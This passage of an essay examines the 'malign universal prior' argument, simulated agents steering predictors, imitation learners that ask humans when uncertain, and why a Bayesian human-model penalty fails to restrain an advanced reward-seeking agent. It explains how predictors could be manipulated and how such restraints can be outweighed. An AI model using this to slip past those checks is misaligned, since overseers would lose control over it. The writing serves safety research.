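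The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024). Agents in a computable universe can't calculate the Solomonoff prior, so any predictors they find in their simulations must be approximations that give an answer after a limited time. Such a predictor doesn't run the program that generates the agents' universe, so the agents would be trying to influence a predictor that never simulates them. This is a strong objection to the original argument as applied to any predictor we could build, but it doesn't apply to a program that reasons about the agents in the way Taylor describes.

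David Matolcsi thinks the argument doesn't need the Solomonoff prior, and *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) replaces it with a more general argument about simulations. Hubinger and colleagues have a related concern that trained predictors might attribute their training data to a simulation run by a future AI system. They warn that asking about unlikely circumstances makes this worse, because strange explanations then become relatively more probable. A person having a thousand years to think and an enormous computer is a very unlikely circumstance. Hubinger and colleagues' ideal solution is a predictor that treats its cameras as particular physical devices, not as any source that produces the same data.

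### What the walls keep out

Once the door closes, outside events such as an election or a phone call can't change what the person types. But what they type still depends on a lifetime of memories from outside the room, including a language, the faces of friends and that morning's news. If the person types a sentence about their sister's divorce, for example, a model of the sister makes that sentence easier to predict.

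These memories are finite, like the artwork in a game, but a typed record would never come close to exhausting them. Typing eight hours a day for a year produces about 41 million characters. At 1 bit each, that is roughly one two-hundred-millionth of a petabyte, Leuenberger's lower figure for a brain's memory. A model of the world the person came from could therefore keep saving bits all year, even though nothing from that world entered the room.

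The walls also don't stop the distant agents, whose interference happens inside a simulation. In everyday prediction, the next observation exposes a false answer, and the program that gave it loses most of its weight. In Taylor's example, that observation comes a year later, after people have acted on the prediction. In Christiano's proposal, it never comes, because nobody gives the recorded person the extra time and the powerful computer.

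If the person is still available, an AI system can ask them when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the person what to do. Suppose a faithful model gives an action one chance in a million, and an equally credible false model gives it a probability of 0.99. The imitator uses the lower probability, so it almost always asks, and the person's answer is evidence against the false model. The questions quickly become rarer, and events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely. This method could work well for an assistant that takes over someone's daily tasks, provided that a faithful model is among those the assistant considers credible, but it can't check the conclusions of a thousand years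 of reflection.

Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that a good imitator of people would be safe, since no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that power would accept human extinction. Their argument is strongest for people in familiar situations. But Christiano's proposal involves a person with far more time and computing power than anyone has ever had, so the record contains no example of what a faithful imitation would look like.

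Designers can also use predictions of a trusted person to restrain an agent that pursues some other reward, by penalising actions the person would be unlikely to take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this restraint is unreliable for an advanced agent if the predictions come from a Bayesian model. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model gives some probability to the person doing something strange. If it gives a harmful action one chance in a thousand, the penalty is only about 10 bits, and a large enough reward outweighs it.
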